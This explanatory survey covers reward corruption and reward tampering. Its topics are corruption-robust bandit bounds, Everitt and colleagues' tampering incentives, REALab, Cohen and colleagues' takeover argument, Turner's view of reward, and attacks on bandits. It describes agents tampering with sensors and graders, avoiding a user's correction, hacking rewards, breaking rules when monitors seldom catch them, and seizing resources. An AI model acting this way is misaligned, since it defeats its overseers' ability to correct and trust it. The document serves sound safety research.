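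The square-root bound applies to corrupted regret. In the two-arm example, the adversary's changes make both arms give the same reward in the first C rounds, so corrupted regret does not increase in those rounds. More generally, the changes can alter the learner's total reward and the comparison arm's total reward by at most C each, so clean and corrupted regret differ by at most 2C. With C = 10,000, clean regret can be up to 20,000 higher.

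Converting the square-root bound to clean regret gives a bound proportional to R + C, because √(C·R) is never more than (C + R)/2. Ito points out that the linear bound follows from the square-root bound but not the other way round, so the square-root bound is the stronger theorem. But designers who care only about true reward still face a loss that grows linearly with C.

Lykouris and colleagues have another lower bound that seems harder to reconcile with Ito's. A learner with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data can check the seemingly worse arm only rarely. An adversary can therefore make the best arm look worse just before a long stretch with hardly any checks. In some games the learner then loses an amount proportional to C, even when measured in corrupted rewards. But this result is about a loss that can occur in a single run, with a probability that does not shrink as the game gets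 longer. The square-root bound applies to an average over runs, in which large gains in some runs can offset large losses in others.

### The best bounds when C is unknown

Tsallis-INF does not need C as an input, and it withstands corruption without epochs or multiple copies. In every round, it calculates a probability for each arm from that arm's estimated total loss so far, where a loss is 1 minus a reward. It divides each observed loss by the probability with which it pulled that arm, which keeps the estimates correct on average even for rarely pulled arms. A penalty term keeps every probability above zero. On uncorrupted rewards, the probability of pulling a worse arm in round t eventually falls to about 1/(gap²·t), which adds up to the usual (log T)/gap² pulls of that arm over the whole game.

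Liu, Wang and Fang (2025) applied another candidate, SAMBA, to corrupted rewards in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*. SAMBA stores only the probability of choosing each arm and adjusts these probabilities slightly after every reward. A false reward therefore affects them only once, and later rewards undo the effect in a number of rounds roughly proportional to how much the reward was altered.

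The table compares the bounds on clean regret for an unknown C, leaving out constants and smaller terms. S is again the sum of 1/gap over the worse arms, and Δ is the smallest gap.

| Algorithm | Clean regret |
|---|---|
| Layered elimination (Lykouris and colleagues) | (1 + KC) · S · log² T |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | KC + S · log² T |
| BARBAT (Hu and Chen) | C + S · log² T |
| Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin) | C + S · log T |
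| SAMBA (Liu, Wang and Fang) | C/Δ + K · log T/Δ |

Tsallis-INF has the best bound of the five. Every learner must lose on the order of C, and any learner that does well on honest data in general must lose on the order of S · log T, so little except the constants can be improved. Zimmert and Seldin's proof assumes a single best arm, but Hu and Chen list a 2024 algorithm of the same family that has the same bound without that assumption.

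These algorithms have to solve an optimisation problem in every round. BARBAT needs only simple arithmetic, but its bound is worse by a factor of log T. SAMBA also needs little computation and avoids the extra logarithm, but its corruption term is C/Δ. If the smallest gap, Δ, is 0.01, the bound allows a loss on the order of 100 points of reward for each point of corruption. SAMBA also needs a step size below a threshold that depends on the gap, and designers do not normally know the gap.

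Bounds that add a multiple of C to the usual regret now also exist for linear contextual bandits, where each arm's mean reward depends on d observable features. In *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, Tani and Futami (2026) give an algorithm whose regret is on the order of d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors, when C is known and the noise has finite variance.

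A learner can do without knowing the corruption level C partly because the adversary is assumed to be weak. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that if the adversary sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward, no algorithm can in general match, for every unknown C, the regret that is possible when C is known. Under weaker adversaries, general-purpose methods can often remove the need to know C.

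A defender of reward corruption as a model of tampering can therefore point out that designers can build a learner whose loss of true reward grows only in proportion to the total corruption, without knowing that total beforehand. With ten arms, a million rounds and a total corruption C of 1,000, the best bounds add a loss on the order of 1,000 points to what the learner would have lost without corruption. The proofs do not depend on the adversary's identity or motives. The alterations may depend on everything the learner did in earlier rounds, so the proofs still hold if the learner's own past actions caused the corruption. They require only that the total stay within C and that the alterations in each round not depend on the arm the learner is about to draw.

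## The view that tampering is something the agent has a reason to do

An adversary in a bandit problem falsifies rewards to make the learner perform badly, whereas a tampering agent falsifies its own rewards because it was built to get high rewards and the false ones are higher. A more capable learner is harder for an adversary to fool, but better at finding ways to raise its own reward. On this view, designers should focus less on helping learners resist false rewards and more on building agents that gain nothing by producing them.

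Everitt and colleagues develop this idea in their 2021 paper, which first appeared in 2019. In their terms, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would raise its observed reward. They expect such goals to matter mainly in systems capable enough to act on them.

### Tracing the paths from action to reward

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for anything else that can vary, such as where the dirt is in a house. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent can observe when it makes that decision. For a cleaning robot, the diagram contains this path:

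first action → state of the house → reward

Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The robot can have a reason to move the dirt, but not to change anything that has no effect on its reward. If every path from a thing to the reward passes through the robot's own later decisions, the robot's only reason to influence that thing is to get better information. For example, it might switch on a light because what it sees guides its next move.

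An ordinary MDP treats the reward function as fixed. In practice it is usually a program on a nearby computer, and the agent may be able to change it. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a circle for the reward function in use at each moment, which creates a second path:

first action → reward function → reward

A third path runs through whatever supplies the reward function with information:

first action → condition of the sensor → observation → reward

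The owners of the house benefit only from the first path, but the robot can collect reward through any of them.

A causal diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible effect. For instance, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by changing it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes this kind of analysis as descriptive because the analysis takes the diagram as given and works out the incentives from it. The conclusions therefore depend on the diagram being correct. If designers wrongly assume that a robot cannot access its own software, they will draw a diagram in which tampering looks impossible.

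### Code, feedback and inputs

An agent can tamper with the reward function directly. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could perhaps use it to set its own score. An agent can also tamper with the feedback that trains or updates the reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains that if an agent learns its reward function from people while trying to maximise it, those people's feedback becomes a target for optimisation. Everitt and colleagues call both reward function tampering because both change the function.

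Tampering with the inputs to a reward function leaves the function itself intact. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived at its destination, and it stops driving. The reward function then correctly calculates the reward for the location the GPS reports, although the car isn't there.

Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. A robot can acceptably change what its camera shows by turning its head. Taping a picture over the lens also changes what the camera shows, but in a way the designers did not allow for. An MDP does not represent this distinction, so the designers have to specify which conditions they expect to hold.

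### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The true reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. Two settings determine whether each diamond and each rock earns an observed reward of 1 or −1, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its tile. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks over a tile that represents the user, both settings change to the correct values.

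Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can push any of them into the goal area. Three plans then give these rewards per round once everything is in place:

| Plan | Observed reward | Score under the initial settings | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond setting and gather everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

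A standard reinforcement learning agent that has learned how the grid works will flip the setting and gather everything, because that plan has the highest observed reward.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper, so that the agent has no use for an opportunity even if it finds one. The advantage of a clear design principle, according to Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, is that nobody has to guess which agents are safe. Their main principle, current-reward-function optimisation, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At each step the agent does the following:

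1. It takes the reward function in use now.
2. It predicts which states each possible plan would lead to.
3. It scores those states with the present function, even if the plan would change the function along the way.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever function is in use by then.

A standard agent planning at time k adds up R(S_t; Θ_t) over the future, where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t the settings at that time. The new agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_k), so it evaluates every future state with the settings at time k. The middle column of numbers in the table shows the resulting values. Flipping the diamond setting is worth 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from gathering only the rocks, so the agent has no reason to flip it.

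But it may still have a reason to avoid correction. Suppose the agent foresees that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is in use then. If it meets the user, it will gather the diamond, which it currently scores at −1, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. In the diagram, the incentive follows a path from the first action through the later reward function to the agent's own later action, and from there to states that the current function scores. With these numbers, the agent gets a true reward of −2, worse than the standard agent's −1.

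Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if it would always follow its present reward function, even if that function changes. Meeting the user then doesn't reduce the reward the agent predicts. The user's tile lies on the direct route to the rocks, so the agent walks over it, receives the correct settings and gathers the diamond. However, the agent has no reason to seek the user out, and if the user were in a far corner, it would presumably go on gathering rocks. It also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

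*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes techniques that make an agent indifferent to some feature of its environment through fairly simple changes to its reward. They are attractive because the indifference should persist even if the agent becomes far more capable than the people controlling it. For the design in the grid, that holds only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

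Two other designs let the agent plan for correction without resisting it. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the true reward and treats what the user tells it as evidence. If it knows the user is reliable, it visits the user as soon as possible. Its remaining incentive is to get more information, which is usually helpful but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. Direct learning also depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about how the user's messages relate to what the user wants. The agent cannot learn that relationship from its data, because it never observes the true reward.

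The alternative is to ask which reward function the user would have provided if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Manipulating the real user does not change the answer, but the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

### Fooling an intact reward function

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can still feed that function false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can stick fake diamonds to its camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in the picture, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then visiting the goal area.

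Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the picture. An agent that predicts its observations well has to keep track of where the real diamond is, because it can clear the lens and see the diamond again. Sticking a fake on the lens does not change that belief, so it earns nothing. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets. An agent that foresees changes to its own predictive model may also have a reason to prevent them, much as the rock-gathering agent avoids the user.

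Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, combining these designs can remove the incentives for both function and input tampering. They leave it to later work to turn the principles into practical algorithms. One obstacle is that the agent needs a reward function it can apply to imagined futures. A program or a reward model could serve as this function, but it is much harder to consult a person's judgement about imagined futures.

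### Putting the reward where the agent can reach it

Ordinary simulators cannot test this view. A simulated robot can rearrange its simulated house, but nothing it does there can affect the software that delivers its reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. They consider it reasonable for games and for robots that work far from the computers that calculate their rewards. It is harder to defend when people provide the feedback, especially if the task involves talking to them.

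Developers of language models try to make the assumption true. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training setup that tests a model's code in a separate environment, so that changes to the model's own workspace do not carry over into the grading program. This blocks one path from action to reward, but another remains open because the submitted code still has to reach the grader.

REALab removes the protected route. In its three-dimensional world, the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can pick up the blocks like any other object. Moving the first block falsifies the reward until the program next updates it. Moving the second also falsifies every later reading, because the program keeps placing the first block relative to the second one's original position. The formal model behind the platform extends the CRMDP by letting the agent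 send queries to whoever provides feedback. A query can be about an action the agent does not take, an idea that decoupled approval later uses.

In one task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Kumar and colleagues describe how three kinds of agent behaved:

- An agent trained on ordinary reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
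- An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator gathered apples and left the blocks alone, although it scored somewhat worse than the demonstrator.
- An agent trained to choose the action with the highest rating from an adviser mostly gathered apples. But whenever it came close enough to a block to change the rating at once, it picked the block up.

The blocks were equally exposed in all three cases, so the differences came from what each agent learned to maximise. This is the best evidence here against treating tampering as the work of an outside adversary, though it comes from observations of a single simple task. Tampering was also unusually attractive in that task, because moving the blocks changed the reward far more than any apple did. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working. They recommend measuring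 the corruption and the true reward, and comparing both with a baseline agent's.

### The argument that an advanced agent would intervene

The agents in REALab had blocks within easy reach. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to control its reward even if the designers had provided no obvious one. Their argument concerns an agent that has to learn from its observations what its goal is. It has six premises:

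1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about what produces its reward.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal that its designers intended.
4. It can test the competing hypotheses cheaply.
5. If it can act in enough different ways, some course of action will probably give it lasting control of its reward.
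6. It can probably defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Suppose a screen displays how satisfied the designers are, from 0 to 1, and a camera passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent might conclude that its goal is to satisfy the designers, or to have a high number in front of the camera. Both fit everything it has seen so far. To find out which is right, it can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

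Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.7 per round and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 10 per cent. If using the card yields nothing under the other hypothesis, a one-round test has an expected reward of 0.1, which is 0.6 less than honest work. If the test succeeds, the agent can gain an extra 0.3 in every later round. Before the test, the expected value of that gain is 0.03 per round, so it takes 20 further rounds to make up for the expected loss.

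When the agent uses the card, it receives a 1, as the camera hypothesis predicts. The designers cannot correct the agent by displaying a 0 afterwards, because the camera hypothesis explains the 0 too. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that the goal was the reward signal itself.

The last two premises explain why this idea is dangerous. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the premise about finding a way to take control is doubtful for a system with few possible actions. Internet access, however, would make many more actions available. An agent in control of its reward could always use more energy to make that control slightly more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that Cohen and colleagues therefore expect the agent to outcompete people for resources,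 leaving too little energy even to grow food.

Critics often accept that an advanced agent would work out where its reward comes from, but deny that it would therefore pursue the reward. A person can know that a drug would feel better than anything else and still refuse it. Cohen argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test different explanations of which events lead to reward, or they would fail at some tasks. But an agent that wants to win a game honestly can also learn what earns points, and it might even play better than one that stops playing to take over the scoreboard.

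The argument also fails if designers can build a capable agent that violates one of the premises. Cohen and colleagues discuss several proposals for doing this, including short-sightedness, imitation and risk aversion, but have concerns about all of them. In the card example, an agent that looked fewer than 20 rounds ahead would not run the test. But the adviser-trained agent in REALab considered only the immediate rating, and it still moved the blocks when it was next to them.

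Risk aversion has the most developed theory. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers just enough of its most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95 per cent of its beliefs. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models, and it sometimes hands the decision to a human mentor. In the card example, the set includes both hypotheses. The card might earn nothing, while honest work earns 0.7 either way, so the agent never tries the card. But if it became 97 per cent sure of the camera hypothesis, the other hypothesis would drop out of the set and the agent would lose this protection.

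Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Taking over its reward signal could be such an event, even if the designers never thought of it. In the long run the agent also performs at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. However, the agent as defined needs far too much computation to run.

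### When breaking a rule pays

Developers can also leave the incentive in place and penalise the violations they detect. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. In simplified form, breaking the rule pays when

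extra reward from the violation > probability of detection × penalty.

Suppose a violation earns an extra 10 points and the penalty for being caught is 50. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty is 5, so the agent scores higher on average by breaking the rule. If it catches one in four, the expected penalty rises to 12.5, which is more than the violation earns.

Baum argues that when breaking safety rules earns more reward than following them, training can favour agents that treat the rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. More training can make this worse if it lowers the chance that violations are detected. A better monitor helps, but the incentive to break the rules returns whenever the left side of the inequality again exceeds the right.

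The same calculation applies to graders that penalise reward hacking. In the training setup that *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, a second model examines code that passes the tests, and submissions it classifies as successful hacks receive zero reward. If such a judge catches 70 per cent of hacks, and hacks always pass the tests, hacking earns an average reward of 0.3. Honest work earns more than that, 0.5, on a task that the model can solve honestly half the time. On a task that it can solve only one time in five, honest work earns 0.2, so the judge would have to catch more hacks to make honest work the better choice.

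## The view that reward trains a system without becoming its goal

Calculations like Baum's show which behaviour earns the most reward on average, but not that a trained system will seek reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people who worry about wireheading usually take this for granted. In his view, reward changes a system by making whatever it just did more likely, and this process need not make the system care about reward.

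### One step of training

The argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, a family that developers widely use to train language models. The system chooses an action at random according to its current probabilities, receives a reward, and changes its parameters:

θ_new = θ + α · (R̂ − b) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

- θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the system's behaviour.
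- π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the system gives to action a in state s.
- ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely.
- R̂ is the observed reward, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable attempts. The difference between them is the *advantage*.
- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose the house robot chooses each morning between cleaning the kitchen, which earns 0.7, and standing in the shower, which it does 10 per cent of the time. Its only parameter is the log-odds of choosing the shower, the logarithm of 0.1/0.9. For this parameter, the gradient term after a shower is 1 minus the shower's probability, or 0.9. With a baseline of 0.7 and a learning rate of 1, a single shower has these effects:

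| | True reward | Corrupted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Change in log-odds | −0.63 | 0.27 |
| New probability of the shower | 5.6% | 12.7% |

With the short-circuited sensor, each visit to the shower makes the next more likely, and the robot drifts towards spending every morning there. The robot needs no concept of reward for this to happen, because reward is only a multiplier in the training program's calculations.

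### Actions the system never tries

Now suppose the robot starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the shower, and training lasts 10,000 mornings. There is about a 1 per cent chance that it ever steps in. In the other 99 per cent of training runs, the false reading never enters the formula, and the robot turns out exactly as it would have with a waterproof sensor. This is true even if the shower's reading is a million instead of 1.

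Some theorems guarantee that a learner finds the highest reward, but they assume that it explores everything or already knows how its world works. Value iteration, for example, estimates each state's value and repeatedly passes the value of high-value states back to the states that lead to them. Turner points out that if drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, anyone who used this algorithm would eventually go there to take them. But a real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. The Q-learning agent that settled on the corrupt tile, by contrast, had only 25 tiles to explore and made random moves.

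Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express the point with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the scoring rule stays fixed, the change in the trait's average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

In the corrupted step above, ω is 1.27 for the shower and 0.97 for the kitchen. If the shower scores 1 and the kitchen 0, the covariance is 0.027, which matches the rise from 10 to 12.7 per cent. If no possible response shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread.

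An act that a system has never tried cannot have been directly reinforced, but it may not stay rare. Neural networks rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero. They also use the same parameters for many responses, so reinforcing one act can make a similar, untried act more likely.

However, rare behaviour spreads slowly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the log-odds of a behaviour grow at a rate proportional to g·π(1 − π), where π is the share of attempts that show it and g is its reward advantage. Under that equation, a behaviour takes nearly ten times as long to grow from 0.1 to 1 per cent of attempts as from 1 to 10 per cent. Beam's developers predicted behaviour after training better when they combined this advantage with how common the behaviour was beforehand. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes reinforcement learning as amplifying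 behaviours that a model picked up in pretraining, when it learned from large amounts of text.

### Selection for reward is also selection for other things

Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it produced people who care about food, friends and children and seldom think about their fitness. Suppose a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things, so the reward alone does not determine which of these the robot will pursue elsewhere.

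Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The reward channel made no errors, so a corruption budget of zero would not have prevented this failure.

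Turner also gives a reason why a capable system might avoid tampering. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot comes to pursue tidy floors. Later, it works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to press buttons, and the floors would get dirtier. A robot that cared about the floors would therefore leave the button alone. This argument works only if the robot acquires the goal of tidiness before any strong interest in the button, and Turner expects that order.

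### Corrupted reward as bad training data

If Turner is right, a false reward matters because of the update it causes, much as in poisoning theory. A planner that works out how to seize its reward signal is then a special case that training may or may not produce.

The fit with the bandit theorems is still imperfect, because their corruption budget C includes changes to arms that the learner never pulls. A shower whose reading is always wrong by 1 uses up a budget of 10,000 in 10,000 rounds, so a bound proportional to C guarantees nothing, even though a policy-gradient robot that never enters the shower is unharmed. A bandit learner is less likely to avoid the corruption, because it has to sample every arm to find the best one.

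Some recent work treats reward hacks as bad data in this sense. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Turner co-authored, addresses the problem that penalising detected hacks can teach a model to hack undetectably. Its method, GRAFT, confines the updates from attempts flagged by a monitor to an extra set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. Deleting them can also remove hacks that the monitor missed. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports this benefit with simple monitors and in models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

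By 2025 language models were hacking their rewards often enough that people asked Turner whether the 2022 essay had been wrong. Turner responded with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Turner thinks nearly all observed hacking consists of finding unintended ways to complete a task, as when a model writes the expected test results into its code. The 2022 essay was instead about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function.

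The line between them is blurry, however. One commenter mentions a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero seconds. Another classes the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make the case consistent with Turner's view. But interfering with a camera also counts as tampering in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper. The model corrupted its reward channel whether or not reward was its goal.

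### Planners and lucky accidents

Turner's argument does not cover systems that plan using a model of their own reward. Ring and Orseau's agents compare the rewards they expect from different plans, so they can choose to tamper without having done it before. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan using a model of reward.

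Critics reply that this leaves out the systems that matter most, because any very capable agent will plan. They add that policy-gradient training can itself produce a network that plans internally, so the type of training algorithm is weak evidence of whether a system will plan. This seems right, but the network might not plan to get reward. If it was trained on tidying, for example, its goal might be tidy floors.

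A system can also tamper by accident early in training and then do it more and more. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can predict what pressing it would do. This requires designers to know every way the system could tamper with its reward, but the case for a general theory of corruption assumes they don't. Accidental tampering also becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows, since an act with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt will happen about ten times in ten million attempts.

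The REALab agent that carried the blocks around and ignored the apples may have learned to do so in this way. Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, even if it has no internal representation of reward. The agent comes close to meeting that definition, but we cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it had learned a habit that had been rewarded or was pursuing reward itself.

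### Systems that already know about reward

In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the system would have learned nothing about reward. Turner has since withdrawn this argument. Before reinforcement learning starts, language models are already trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that try to maximise their reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

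This concession weakens the protection that comes from never having tried tampering. Suppose a coding model reasons about what the grader probably checks, writes its program accordingly and passes. The update reinforces the reasoning along with the program. If this happens on thousands of ordinary tasks, the model may acquire a general habit of working out what will score well. It could then tamper the first time it sees an opportunity, even though no update had reinforced tampering. The 2022 essay itself allowed for a similar route, in which someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes more motivated by reward.

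Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, make a broader point. They describe three kinds of system that could do equally well in training:

- A *reward-seeker* tries to get reward.
- A *schemer* tries to get reward because doing well in training lets it pursue some other, long-term goal later.
- A *kludge* has a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together earn full reward.

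Since all three behave alike in training, they receive the same reward, so other influences must determine which one develops, such as what the model learned in pretraining or which kind of reasoning is simplest. Mallen and Shlegeris also agree with Turner about untried acts, and think many current models finish training without certain hacks that would have increased their reward because the models never happened to try them.

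### Varied training

Kludges become harder to maintain as training grows more varied, because a drive tailored to one task helps little with others. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a toy model in which every attempt is either reward-seeking or not. Skill at each approach improves with practice, and progress in one environment partly carries over to others. If 5 per cent carries over to each other environment, an approach that works in 100 environments improves about six times as fast as one that works in one.

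In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate given enough different environments, as long as it earns more reward at first and carries over to new environments at least as well as the alternatives. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes. The model relies on strong assumptions, such as that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a system do that task by reward-seeking. A commenter notes that arithmetic is useful in many environments without being reward-seeking, so varied training could favour general competence instead.

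Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a formal account of why traits spread. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, a greater variety of environments favours strategies that work across them. But Mallen and Shlegeris point out that developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one drive for each could be enough.

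### What evidence would separate the two sides

Neither high scores nor reward hacking can settle whether a system has reward as its goal. Meinke (2026), who thinks current models are already reward-seeking fairly generally, gives the example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* of a model that could cheat on its tests but decides that a grader would probably notice. It behaves as intended only because it expects to be caught if it cheats. The boat that circled the lagoon, by contrast, hacked its reward without any concept of reward.

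The two views make different predictions when something separates reward from the task:

| Change | System with trained habits or other goals | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| A new way to get reward without doing the task | Does the task | Takes the reward |
| News that the grader wants something the user does not | Does not systematically switch to the grader's side | Follows the grader |
| Convincing evidence that nobody will grade the work | Behaves much as before | Stops working for the grader's approval |

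Under Turner's conditions for the first test, a system would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time in a wide range of situations, and do so by influencing the signal itself. The preference would also have to come from ordinary training, without instructions to maximise reward. Even then, the system might be imitating stories about misbehaving AI, so a further check would be to repeat the experiment with a model that had never read about AI. On the second test, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found a shift towards the grader during the training of an OpenAI model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found none in the open model Olmo 3.

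A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. A statement such as "To get higher reward, I should do this" could express a goal, but Turner notes that it could also be a loose way of talking about doing well, or a phrase picked up from pretraining.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) proposes a more direct experiment called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to scrap it afterwards. But such a system may not believe the offer, and one that wants to stay in use would have a reason to refuse. If developers then train the system to pass such tests, it may simply learn to distrust them.

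## Whether the corruption depends on the learner's choice

The best bandit guarantees limit the extra loss to the order of C, but only if the alterations in each round do not depend on the arm the learner is about to choose. Tampering seems to break this condition. The robot's sensor gives a false reading because the robot stepped into the shower, and it would have read correctly in the kitchen. Bandit theory has a separate model for corruption that can depend on the learner's choice, and its results are much less encouraging.

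### An adversary that sees the choice

A strong adversary sees which arm the learner has pulled and what reward it produced before choosing the reward the learner will receive. Its budget counts only changes to rewards that the learner receives, whereas a weak adversary's budget also counts changes to the rewards of arms that the learner does not pull.

Suppose a learner has come to prefer arm B, which pays out with probability 0.3. It still tries arm A, which pays out with probability 0.7, in about one round out of a hundred, chosen at random. An adversary can hide A's advantage by cancelling its payouts. A weak adversary does not know when the learner will next try A, so it has to cancel A's payouts in every round, which uses about 7,000 units of budget over 10,000 rounds. A strong adversary can act only in the hundred or so rounds when the learner pulls A, so it cancels about 70 payouts.

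Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that the difference in timing and the difference in counting are equivalent. A strong adversary could plan its report for each arm before the learner draws one, for example 0 for A and the truth for B, and then carry out whichever part applies. It is therefore the same as an adversary that commits in advance but whose corruption is counted only for the arm the learner pulls. The difference matters only if the learner chooses at random.

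### Steering a learner with a few false rewards

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied what a strong adversary can do to standard algorithms. The adversary chooses a suboptimal target arm and tries to make the learner pull it in all but o(T) rounds, so that the other arms' share of the rounds shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

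In the simplest version, the adversary knows every arm's mean reward. Whenever the learner pulls an arm that is better than the target, the adversary lowers the reward by slightly more than the difference between the two arms' means, so that the target looks best. An algorithm with logarithmic regret then pulls each of the other arms only on the order of log T times. The adversary changes rewards only in those rounds, so the total corruption is also on the order of log T.

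For example, suppose UCB plays the two-arm game for a million rounds and the adversary cancels every payout from A. If the averages are near their expected values, UCB pulls A only about 300 times. The adversary cancels about 210 payouts, and UCB loses nearly 400,000 points.

Jun and colleagues proved that the adversary can do about as well without knowing the means. Each time the learner pulls a non-target arm, the adversary lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average a safe distance below the target's. They tested this attack on UCB and on ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually pulls the arm with the best average so far but sometimes picks one at random. In 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy pulled the worse of two arms 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. In ten million rounds, UCB pulled the worse arm all but two times under attack and 156 times without it.

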